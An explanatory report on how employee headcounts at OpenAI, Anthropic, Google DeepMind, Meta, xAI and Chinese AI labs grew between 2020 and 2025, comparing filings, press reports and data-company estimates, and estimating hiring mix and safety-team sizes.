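# Employee headcount growth at frontier AI labs, 2020–2025

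## How do we know how many people work at an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops general-purpose AI models that are among the best available. Between 2020 and 2025, the main ones were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta's AI groups, Elon Musk's xAI, and a few Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Over those years, the leading labs grew from hundreds of employees or fewer to thousands.

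People who forecast AI progress track headcount because research depends on computing power and on the people who choose the experiments, build the software and run the training. Forecasters who extrapolate from past progress assume, often without saying so, that these inputs will keep growing as they did. But the labs had little obligation to publish headcounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies, while Google and Meta report staff for the whole group rather than for AI work alone. Most of the record comes from sources that differ in which workers they include.

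Headcount here means the number of people a company employs on a given date, excluding contractors unless stated. Average headcount is the mean number of employees over a financial year. The annual growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, calculated as (later value ÷ earlier value) raised to the power 1 ÷ (years between the two values). For example, a lab that goes from 200 employees at the end of 2022 to 1,800 at the end of 2024 has grown ninefold in two years, so its annual growth factor is the square root of nine, or 3. If it had 600 employees at the end of 2023 and hired at a steady pace that year, its average headcount for 2023 was 400, a third below its year-end headcount.

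### Filings, statements and leaks

The best evidence for any of the private labs is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. A company files an S-1 before it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Headcounts in an S-1 normally cover the whole group, including foreign subsidiaries, but exclude contractors. However, the filing gives headcounts for few dates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites two of its figures, roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

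Form 5500 is a yearly US government return on an employee benefit plan, such as the 401(k) retirement accounts that most large American employers offer. It states how many people the plan covers on the first and last day of the year, and the signatory declares it true under penalty of perjury. It counts plan members rather than employees, and it leaves out contractors and most staff abroad. It can also be filed many months after the year it covers. Anthropic filed its 2024 return on 15 October 2025.

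UK companies report their average number of employees in annual accounts, which are the main official source for Google DeepMind's headcount. The accounts cover the staff of one legal entity, so they leave out colleagues in California who are employed by another company in the same group. Because the figure is an average, it also lags the true headcount of a fast-growing firm.

Executives know how many people their companies employ, but they round the figures and seldom explain who is counted. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from approximately 300 to 950 people in less than a year. It is unclear whether the 950 included contractors, interns or people who had accepted an offer but not yet started. The S-1 figure for December 2024 is within about 1% of 950,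 so the imprecision made little difference in this case.

Press reports based on insiders' accounts supply headcounts for most of the dates that filings don't cover. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, a late 2023 article by the journalist Pasricha for the technology news site The Information, put Anthropic at 300 employees, up from 85 at the start of that year, and OpenAI at 770, up from 375 in February. Such figures depend on how the person who leaked them defined an employee, which readers rarely learn.

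A vague date can make a headcount figure as misleading as an unclear definition can. Contrary Research also lists Anthropic as having 1,097 employees "as of 2025". The company began that year with about 940 people and, according to Fortune (2025), had about 2,300 by early December, so 1,097 can only describe the first months of the year. Plotting it at the middle or end of the year would make it look as if Anthropic had nearly stopped hiring.

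### Checking Anthropic's growth in 2024

Anthropic in 2024 is an unusually good test case because a plan return, the S-1, an executive's remark and press reports all concern the same twelve months. Anthropic's 2024 Form 5500, formally the U.S. Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan*, shows 273 active participants at the start of the year and 870 at the end.

| Evidence | Around the start of 2024 | End of 2024 | Growth factor |
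|---|---|---|---|
| Active plan participants, return to the U.S. Department of Labor | 273 | 870 | 3.2 |
| Pasricha for the start, S-1 via EconoTimes for the end | about 300 | about 940 | 3.1 |
| Fortune for the start, S-1 via EconoTimes for the end | about 500 | about 940 | 1.9 |

The plan return's count is 27 below Pasricha's 300 at the start of the year and about 70 below the S-1's 940 at the end, or 9% and 7% lower. Employees who chose not to save for retirement don't explain the gap, because the form counts them too. Its instructions define active participants as people currently in employment that the plan covers, including anyone eligible to have the employer pay part of their wages into a 401(k) (U.S. Department of Labor, 2024). Anthropic's plan had 896 people at the end of the year, made up of the 870 active participants and 26 who had left the company but still had benefits due.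 Only 803 of the 896 had an account balance, so using the number of accounts as the headcount would give a much larger error than using the active count.

The plan's eligibility rules are a more likely explanation for the missing 70 people. The plan excludes "non-resident aliens", which in practice should mean most employees in foreign offices. Interns and part-time, temporary and seasonal workers can join only after a year of service. New full-time employees join on the first day of the next pay period, so someone who started just before New Year would not yet count. Anthropic added about 640 people over the year, or about twelve a week, so this delay could account for a dozen or so of the missing 70. Foreign staff probably make up much of the rest, but the return has no line that would confirm this.

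This undercount has little effect on the growth rate, because the plan missed a similar share of the staff at the start and end of the year. Headcount grew by a factor of 3.2 according to the plan and 3.1 according to the company-wide counts.

Fortune reported that Anthropic had around 500 employees in late 2023, which would reduce the growth factor for 2024 to 1.9. If so, about 227 employees were outside the retirement plan at the start of 2024 and only about 70 at the end, even though the company nearly doubled in size. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic's foreign offices were presumably growing too. Amodei also gave 300 as the starting figure. Fortune's 500 may well be a correct count from some months into 2024 with the wrong date.

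### Estimates from LinkedIn profiles

Several data companies sell headcounts for thousands of firms, based largely on what people write about themselves on LinkedIn and similar sites. These companies publish little about their methods. Their counts miss employees who have no profile, and can wrongly include contractors, former employees who never updated their profiles, and people who name a company because they use its products or once held a grant from it. The data companies must also decide which names and pages belong to the same firm.

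Headcount estimates can be badly wrong, as two figures for OpenAI in 2025 show. Clay's *OpenAI* (2025) put the company at 5,527 employees on 9 June, while Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) put it at 2,659 on 11 July. OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time, so mass departures cannot explain the difference.

Both pages contain figures that look unreliable. Unify's summary lists 5,012 employees in New York, nearly twice its worldwide total, but further down the page it lists only 174 there. It also gives two different counts of engineers, 650 and 1,480. Clay reports a monthly change of 14.43%, which would multiply the staff by five if sustained for a year. A change in how Clay matched profiles to the company seems more likely than such a surge in hiring.

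Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, splits OpenAI's employees across separate entities. *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) lists 464 employees at the operating company in December 2025. Revelio Labs counts nearly all the others under the foundation, which *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) classifies as a financial services company with 10,021 employees in June 2026. A reader who looked up only the operating company would think OpenAI was a small firm.

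The larger entry also looks too high. Revelio Labs lists 3,124 people at the end of 2023, about four times the 770 that Pasricha had reported shortly before. Its regional breakdown for 2026 includes 427 people in South Asia with a median salary of $13,000 and 102 in sub-Saharan Africa with a median of $21,000. Those salaries are too low to be plausible for OpenAI's engineers or sales staff, but they would fit outsourced workers or people with only a loose tie to the company. Revelio's page does not show which they are.

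Its figure for the second quarter of 2025, 5,687, is close to Clay's 5,527. This agreement is only weak evidence for either figure, because two firms that use similar profiles tend to make the same mistakes.

An official document can also mislead when it covers the wrong legal entity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists one employee and $14,076 in pay and benefits for the nonprofit at the top of the group, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Those figures are presumably correct, but the return covers only the foundation, and the staff are employed by the businesses it controls, which develop and sell the models. Revelio Labs shows 4,725 people under the foundation's name at the end of 2024.

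The same tax form was a good source when OpenAI's nonprofit was itself the employer. For 2016, OpenAI's first full year, the form listed 52 people. That count was meant to cover everyone employed at any point in the calendar year, so it would include people who had left before December.

### What the choice of source does to the trend

The research group Epoch AI maintains the most widely used public dataset on the labs' staff numbers. It takes figures from companies, their executives and employees, and established news outlets, but excludes proprietary databases such as Revelio's. Epoch says it does this because it wants a free resource with transparent sourcing. Transparent sourcing makes the figures easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. The dataset tries to count full-time, permanent staff.

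*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset records headcounts. Each entry has a confidence rating and a type, which shows whether the number covers the full company, its main AI division, a single division or role, or contractors. An entry is rated "Confident" if a primary or official source gives a specific figure, "Likely" if the figure comes from a credible secondary source, such as a news report with insider sources, and "Uncertain" if the evidence is weaker. The 2016 figure of 52 employees is rated "Confident" because it comes from the tax return.

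These rules exclude the worst errors but leave few data points. In September 2025 the dataset held 40 staff counts for seven companies. By December 2026 it held 51, and the database included eleven companies, four of which Epoch AI left off its main chart. Gaps between reports can be long. When Epoch AI calculated revenue per employee and lacked recent staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic, it assumed that each company's headcount had kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. That is reasonable for a short gap, but the resulting estimate adds no new information about hiring.

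Epoch AI also warns that its comparisons between labs are rough. Many of OpenAI's employees do support work, such as recruitment or legal affairs, while their counterparts at Google may work outside the AI division. Labs also differ in how much work they outsource.

In autumn 2025, a forecaster took the opposite approach, relying mostly on market-research estimates from firms such as RocketReach and LeadIQ, and got different results. Those estimates put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees, growing by a factor of 2.0 a year, and Anthropic at about 2,300, growing by a factor of 2.4. Epoch AI's counts gave annual growth factors of 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. For OpenAI, the market-research and press figures agreed until the end of 2023, after which the market-research figures were about twice as high. For Anthropic, the market-research figures started higher and the press figures caught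 up, so growth looks slower in the market-research data.

Small differences in a growth factor compound quickly. Extended to 2027, the market-research trends give OpenAI 26,000 employees and Anthropic 11,000, while the trends from Epoch AI's counts give OpenAI 7,400 and Anthropic 14,000. Which company is projected to be larger therefore depends on the source. Careless dating can have a similar effect because some market-research estimates specify only a year. The forecaster found that placing them at a different point in that year could shift a growth factor by as much as 0.4, more than the difference between the two sources' growth factors for OpenAI.

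Anthropic's S-1 can now be used to check the two estimates of its growth. Headcount rose from about 940 to about 5,300 in 21 months, a factor of 2.7 a year, which is almost exactly midway between the estimates. For OpenAI, headcount itself is a better guide to which sources to trust, because the estimates differ by a factor of two rather than a few tenths. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, has cautioned against the higher numbers, and the faults in the profile-based counts also give reason to doubt them.

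## How fast did OpenAI and Anthropic grow, and what were the new staff hired to do?

OpenAI's staff grew about 12-fold from February 2023 to March 2026, and Anthropic's grew about 29-fold over almost the same period. OpenAI still had more employees in early 2026, but Anthropic had grown by a larger factor in every period for which figures are available for both companies.

### OpenAI's headcount

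OpenAI's headcount in 2020 is usually given as 120 to 150 people, without a specific month. Its 2016 tax return listed 52 people, which implies slow growth of about 20% to 30% a year over that period.

OpenAI's headcount is better documented from 2023, when it more than doubled to 770, as Pasricha reported in The Information. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and over 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, according to *End of an Era*, an October 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete. By October 2024, OpenAI had 1,700 employees, so at least 55% of them had joined within the past year.

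A chart of OpenAI's leadership in The Information, last updated on 26 November 2025, gives "more than 3,000 employees". Less than four months later, Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report that put the company at about 4,500. The 50% increase between these figures probably overstates OpenAI's growth, because "more than 3,000" is only a minimum and, as Epoch AI warns, a staff count may be months old when a news outlet reports it. Steady growth to 4,500 would give about 3,400 employees at the end of 2025 if measured from 3,000 in November, or about 3,900 if measured from 1,700 in October 2024. The true figure is probably between the two.

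| Date | Headcount | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 120–150 | Commonly quoted range | Low: month and definition unknown |
| February 2023 | 375 | The Information | Medium: press report, definition unclear |
| November 2023 | 770 | The Information and Obsolete | Fairly high: two outlets agree, though they may share a source |
| October 2024 | 1,700 | Obsolete | Medium: rounded |
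| November 2025 | more than 3,000 | The Information | Low: a minimum, possibly out of date |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | Tetley, relaying the Financial Times | Medium: two unnamed insiders |
| End of 2026 | about 8,000 | Tetley, relaying the Financial Times | A target, not a count |

These figures make the higher estimates from data companies less plausible. If OpenAI had 7,400 employees in autumn 2025, as the market-research estimates implied, it must have lost almost 3,000 people by March while planning a hiring drive. Unify's figure of 2,659 for July 2025 fits the press reports well, but this may be luck, since there are errors elsewhere on its page.

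The target of 8,000 would roughly continue the recent rate of growth. To reach it, headcount would have to grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with 2.0 a year from October 2024 to March 2026.

### Anthropic's headcount

A group of people who left OpenAI started Anthropic. Anthropic's S-1 mentions seven co-founders. *Anthropic*, a Contrary Research profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues, describes a wider group made up of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 others who eventually followed. Those 15 people would have been 10% to 13% of OpenAI's staff at the time.

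Press reports and the S-1 give headcounts for 2023, the end of 2024 and September 2026. Fortune reported about 2,300 employees in early December 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported 2,500 in late February, which suggests about 2,350 at the end of 2025.

In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said that Anthropic had reached 800 people in the first seven or eight months of the year, then added only 100 to 150 over the next three months. He warned that the numbers were not exact.

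| Date | Headcount | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | about 15 | Guo and colleagues | Low: the group arrived over an unknown period |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information | Medium: press report |
| Late 2023 | 300 | The Information | Fairly high: Amodei gave the same figure |
| About August 2024 | 800 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Medium: Amodei speaking from memory |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes, citing the S-1 | High: regulatory filing, supported by the Form 5500 |
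| Early December 2025 | about 2,300 | Fortune | Medium: press report |
| End of 2025 | about 2,350 | Interpolated between Fortune's two figures | Medium: the two reports are close together |
| February 2026 | 2,500 | Fortune | Medium: rounded |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | EconoTimes, citing the S-1 | High: regulatory filing |

### When each company grew fastest

The dates for the two companies do not match exactly, but they are close enough to compare annual growth factors.

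| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (OpenAI) or early 2021 (Anthropic) to early 2023 | 1.3–1.7 | about 2.4 |
| During 2023 | about 2.5 | about 3.5 |
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Late 2024 to early 2026 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Early 2023 to early 2026 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The growth factors in the first row are rough. OpenAI's depends on which month of 2020 the starting figure is from, and Anthropic's depends on how quickly its founding group assembled.

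In percentage terms, OpenAI's headcount grew fastest in 2023, the year after it released ChatGPT, and almost as fast in 2024. Its percentage growth then slowed, even though it was hiring more people than ever. It added about 85 people a month between November 2023 and October 2024, and about 165 a month from then until March 2026.

Measured over whole years, Anthropic also grew fastest in 2023. By Amodei's figures, it grew even faster in early 2024, from 300 to 800 people in seven or eight months, which is equivalent to almost fivefold growth in a year. Growth sped up again in 2026, when headcount rose from 2,500 in late February to 5,300 at the end of September, equivalent to about 3.6-fold growth in a year.

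### Why Anthropic slowed its hiring in 2024

Amodei said that the slowdown in the second half of 2024 was deliberate, arguing that "talent density beats talent mass". He preferred a company of 100 very able people committed to its mission to one of 1,000 in which 200 are just as able and committed and 800 are random employees from big technology firms. The larger company has more talent in total, but he said that people who trust their colleagues need fewer rules and have fewer political disputes to settle. He thought the danger point came at about 1,000 employees, which Anthropic was then approaching. The company hired many theoretical physicists, who he said learn quickly, and senior people from other firms in the field.

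Anthropic's hiring slowed only briefly. By Amodei's figures, the company went from adding about 65 people a month to adding between 33 and 50. The S-1's figure of about 940 employees at the end of December suggests hiring stayed slow for the rest of the year. In 2025 Anthropic added almost 120 people a month, nearly twice the rate before the slowdown, and at least 60% of its staff at the end of that year had been there for less than twelve months. In February 2026 Amodei said he spent at least a third of his time on company culture, according to Fortune.

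### What jobs were the companies trying to fill?

Job advertisements are the best evidence of what the new staff were hired to do. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the open roles at several labs for Epoch AI and compared the mix at OpenAI and Anthropic with that of a year earlier (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026).

| Share of open roles | OpenAI | Anthropic |
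|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, early 2025 | 18% | 17% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 28% | 31% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI, early 2025 | 11% | 5% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 17% | 11% |
| Research, March 2026 | 7% | 12% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. Much of the increase came from technical staff who help customers find uses for AI and build it into their businesses, under titles such as "Forward Deployed Engineer" and "Solutions Architect". Denain and Hutcheson think this suggests that customers were struggling to make full use of the products.

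Nearly half of the open sales roles were outside the United States. Anthropic was recruiting more heavily in Europe, and OpenAI in the Asia-Pacific region. This is consistent with Anthropic's plan to triple its international workforce, which Guo and colleagues date to September 2025.

OpenAI was also hiring to build hardware. It advertised 21 roles in chip design, 15 for a portable consumer device and seven in robotics. The chip roles made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total, including about 50 in research. The three hardware projects together had almost as many openings as research, although some of the robotics jobs may count as both. Anthropic had no openings in chip design. It was looking for people to oversee data centres that outside firms design and build, and for lawyers to negotiate the contracts.

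Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there. A team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet, and one listing for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. Counting postings could understate research hiring if labs recruit many researchers through one general advertisement or approach them directly.

The mix of openings also changes faster than the mix of staff. Suppose 17% of a company's 2,500 employees work in sales, and it hires another 2,500 people, 31% of them for sales. The sales share of its staff would rise only to 24%. The postings are good evidence that both companies were shifting towards selling and deploying their models, but they cannot show how many salespeople either one employed. They also provide little information about the people who joined in 2023 and 2024, when both companies grew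 by larger factors. According to its *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI now archives both companies' postings daily, which should make later shifts easier to follow.

### How many people worked on safety?

How many of the new staff worked on safety depends heavily on how safety work is defined. A narrow definition covers alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A broad one also includes preventing misuse, protecting the models from theft, and working on policy.

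The most detailed count of a specific group of OpenAI staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. About 16 of them remained by August 2024. Those who left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the Superalignment team. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than all humans combined, and OpenAI dissolved it after Leike left in May.

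Thirty people were about 4% of OpenAI's staff in late 2023. By August 2024, the company probably had about 1,500 employees, and the 16 who remained from that group were about 1% of them. Growth in the rest of the company alone would have halved the group's share to 2%, and the departures roughly halved it again.

These figures have weaknesses. Kokotajlo had left four months before the interview, and his count seems to follow one group without adding replacements. He acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Later accounts also exaggerated the loss slightly. Goldman reported that "nearly half" had gone, which matches 14 out of 30, but Obsolete cited the same report as saying "more than half".

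Some of the people who left OpenAI went to Anthropic to do safety work. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved there, according to Fortune (2024). The decline in safety staff across the labs was therefore smaller than OpenAI's loss.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at four labs as of March 2026. According to Mentat, a website that summarised the column, she put the total at about 373 full-time staff, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

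| Lab and date | Who counts | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2023 | AGI safety staff, per Kokotajlo in Goldman | about 30 | 4% |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | Those of the 30 who remained | about 16 | 1% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Safety staff, per Olson via Mentat | about 200 | 4.4% |
| Four labs, March 2026 | Safety staff, per Olson via Mentat | about 373 | 3.4% |

Kokotajlo and Olson counted different groups, so the rise from 16 to 200 at OpenAI does not mean that its safety staff grew twelvefold. Counting a single team can give a far lower number. In February 2026, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, whose task was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, Axios reported. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), from the commentary site Intelligibberish, says the team had seven members. That was less than 0.2% of the company, while Olson's estimate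 for safety staff a month later was 4.4%.

Olson's figures give only an upper limit for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from her total leaves about 170 people, presumably split between the other two. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would be about 7% of its staff. The same number would be a smaller share of Google DeepMind's larger staff.

Anthropic's share could be higher than 7% under a broad definition, because it is unclear how many security, policy and misuse specialists Olson included. The company was recruiting more of these specialists in 2026. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes openings for experts in specific kinds of dangerous misuse, and a spokesperson said Anthropic regularly hires such experts to test its models before release. A count limited to alignment researchers would exclude most of these experts.

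Another approach is to measure what the labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and used an AI model to classify each one as safety, capabilities or other work. The analysis treats its Google DeepMind result as the closest to how researchers spend their time, because that list includes ordinary papers, while the OpenAI and Anthropic lists consist of posts that each company chose to put on its website. A lab that publishes its safety research but keeps its commercial research secret will look more focused on safety than it is.

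### Did the safety share fall?

There is strong evidence that the share of OpenAI's staff working on safety fell in 2024. Total headcount more than doubled in the year to October, while a known group of safety researchers shrank by almost half. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October. Kokotajlo said that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" as the company turned towards products. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because there is no early count of its safety staff for comparison. But its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and by 2026 sales was its largest category of open roles, so the share probably fell there too.

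In their defence, the labs say that safety is not only the job of their safety teams. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic wanted all of its nearly 1,000 employees to understand that safety was among its highest priorities, if not the highest. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had also set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, and other staff worked on the safety of its existing models. That work overlaps with research on the safety of future models, which produced some of the best methods for controlling current ones.

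This is a good reason to distrust low estimates such as 0.2%. A researcher who estimated the size of the whole field in 2025 similarly said that counting only full-time safety teams could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time. But the defence does not account for the specialists who left OpenAI altogether in 2024. Employees who regard safety as a priority also don't do the same job as full-time alignment researchers.

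People disagree about how much a fall in the share of staff working on safety would matter. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, considered the threat to humanity overhyped, and would presumably worry less about a small safety team. Rapid growth makes it harder to hold the share steady. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees, it will need about 355 safety staff to match Olson's estimate of its share in March 2026, roughly 155 more than she counted.

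## How many people worked on AI at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs?

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups get much of their support staff from their parent companies, so a thousand employees at Google DeepMind probably include more researchers and engineers than a thousand at OpenAI. An AI division's headcount may also leave out people elsewhere in the company who work on AI research or products, as Epoch AI points out.

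Differences in outsourcing matter most for xAI, which directly employed many of its data annotators instead of using contractors. These annotators write and rate examples for training models.

### What Google DeepMind's UK accounts leave out

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. UK accounts usually give a company's average headcount, but DeepMind's accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 have no note on employee numbers. They show only what other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent, charged DeepMind for staff. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 explains that those companies directly employ its workforce.

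| Year | Staff and related costs | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £467 million | little change |
| 2021 | £969 million | +108% |
| 2022 | £595 million | −39% |
| 2023 | £826 million | +39% |
| 2024 | £1,012 million | +22% |

The 2020 figure comes from TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021), and the rest come from the company's own accounts. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives £468 million for 2019. Both articles put DeepMind's staff at around 1,000.

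These costs are a poor guide to hiring. DeepMind is very unlikely to have doubled its staff in 2021 and then lost two-fifths of them in 2022. The swings in cost may reflect pay in Alphabet shares, whose price rose by about two-thirds in 2021 and fell by almost two-fifths in 2022. This explanation holds only if the group charged DeepMind close to the market price for the shares, and the accounts do not show whether it did.

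Total spending is even more misleading. DeepMind's administration expenses fell from £1,391 million in 2023 to £1,114 million in 2024, even though its staff costs rose by £186 million. The fall came from other charges within the group, which dropped from about £565 million to about £102 million.

At the 2020 average cost of about £467,000 per employee, the 2024 bill would have paid for roughly 2,200 people. The true number was probably lower, because pay for AI researchers rose over those years. The 2020 average also assumes 1,000 employees, and it is unclear whether the UK company paid all of them.

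Most of the division's staff were probably outside the UK. The UK company had no foreign branches, and McCracken (2024) wrote in *The Future According to Google* that much of the team under Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, was in Silicon Valley. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* puts 56% of the staff in North America in March 2026 and 26%, or about 1,000 people, in Northern Europe.

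DeepMind's British staff may appear in the accounts of Google's main UK business. City AM reported that that business's headcount fell from 7,422 to 7,029 in 2024 but gave no separate figure for DeepMind, so a cut in Google's UK sales team could easily hide growth in AI research.

### How much of Google DeepMind's growth came from the merger?

In April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced its creation through the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, a Google research group that had worked mostly in the United States. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), its UK accounts for 2023, states that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". If so, the 39% rise in staff costs that year must have come from something else, such as hiring or higher pay.

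The best worldwide figure for Google DeepMind is around 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier, according to The Information's organisation chart of 18 March 2025. The Information repeated both numbers in an update that September, so the 5,600 figure dates from March or earlier.

The 2,500 seems more likely to be the merged lab's staff than DeepMind's alone, even though two years before March 2025 was a month before the merger. TechTalks reported that DeepMind had around 1,000 people in 2021, so DeepMind alone would have had to grow 2.5-fold in about a year and a half, during which its UK staff costs fell. If the figure is for the merged lab, the merger added at most about 1,500 people, and fewer if DeepMind had been hiring since 2021.

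Some of the next 3,100 people also came from inside Google. In October 2024, Google moved the team behind its Gemini assistant app into the division, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Adds Gemini Team to DeepMind in AI Streamlining Push* (2024). The Information mentions several such transfers but doesn't give their size.

Data from Zeki Data, a UK firm that tracks AI researchers and engineers through public information, allow a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from hiring. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff had grown by 27% a year since 2022. At that rate, 2,500 people would have become about 4,000 in two years, so hiring would explain about half of the increase to 5,600. Transferred teams and faster growth in other roles would explain the rest. The hiring share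 could be smaller, because Zeki may have counted some transferred staff as growth.

Headcount grew from 2,500 to 5,600 in two years, a factor of 1.5 per year. The forecaster who relied mostly on market-research estimates in autumn 2025 got a growth factor of 1.4 but a higher headcount, about 6,700. Revelio Labs gives a far lower count of 4,013 for March 2026, with 22% of staff in sales and marketing and 36% in finance and operations, which is odd for a research division. The Information's figure of 5,600 is the safest of the three, although its definition of an employee is unknown.

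These growth rates are all well below those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose research and engineering staff grew by 97% and 152% a year in Zeki's data. Google DeepMind started from a larger base, but it also began to lose more people for each one it hired. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two, so about half of its hiring replaced people who had left. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1, and Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving Google DeepMind.

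### Meta's AI groups

Meta publishes a headcount for the whole company, about 74,000 at the end of 2024, but not for its AI groups. The oldest of these is FAIR, a research laboratory founded in 2013. In February 2023, Meta created a product group, usually called GenAI, which took over development of its Llama models. Neither group's size is known well enough to calculate a growth rate.

In June 2025, Meta combined FAIR, its AI product teams and a new model-building team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the division in a memo that named 11 recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the time Meta paused hiring for the division in August, it had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, according to The Wall Street Journal.

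This drive became famous for its pay offers, but it added few people. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, leaving just under 3,000 employees, according to CNBC. The division must therefore have had about 3,600 people before the cuts, and the 50 recruits made up between 1% and 2% of them. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, the new team where many of the recruits worked.

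| Group | Date | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR | 2020–2025 | unknown |
| GenAI | 2023–2025 | unknown |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | before the October 2025 cuts | about 3,600, calculated from press reports |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | after the cuts | just under 3,000, from unnamed insiders |

Nolan reports Zeki data showing that three researchers and engineers joined Meta in 2025 for every one who left. That ratio is compatible with a shrinking AI division, because it covers the whole year and excludes managers and non-technical staff. Meta also encouraged people who lost their jobs in October to apply for others within the company, and anyone who succeeded would have left the AI division without leaving Meta.

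The figure of 3,000 is not a count of researchers either, since it also covers infrastructure and product staff.

### xAI with and without its annotators

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team of 12, including himself. The company later hired many data annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, to help train its chatbot, Grok, and they became its largest team.

In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of its roughly 1,500 annotators, Business Insider reported. The evidence included the membership of the annotators' main chat channel, which fell from more than 1,500 to just over 1,000. Channel membership is a reasonable guide to team size, though it can include managers and people who have moved to other work.

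There is no comparably good figure for xAI's engineers and other staff at that date, so any total depends on assumptions. To illustrate, the table shows how much the layoffs would have reduced xAI's headcount if it had 500 or 1,000 other employees. These figures are not estimates.

| Staff other than annotators | Total before layoffs | Total after layoffs | Fall in total | Fall without annotators |
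|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 25% | none |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 20% | none |

A chart of xAI's total headcount would show a sharp fall in September 2025 that might not appear if annotators were excluded. The fall may also have been temporary, since xAI said at the time that it would expand its team of specialist annotators tenfold.

xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025. A later headcount for the combined company may include content moderators and advertising salespeople who don't work on Grok. Comparing it with an earlier count for xAI alone would greatly exaggerate the lab's hiring.

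### How large were the Chinese labs?

The best Chinese figures come from Zhipu and MiniMax, which prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in late 2025. Like Anthropic's S-1, their listing documents carry legal liability for false statements. Zhipu had 883 employees at the end of June 2025, 657 of them (74%) in research and development. MiniMax had 385 at the end of September, also with about 74% in research and development.

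DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, published no such documents in this period. Press accounts give rough figures of fewer than 200 people at DeepSeek in early 2025, when its R1 model made it famous, and about 300 at Moonshot late that year. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and some of the fund's staff may have worked for the lab without being counted.

| Lab | Date | Headcount |
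|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | more than 3,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | October 2025, after cuts | just under 3,000 |
| Anthropic | end of 2025 | about 2,350 |
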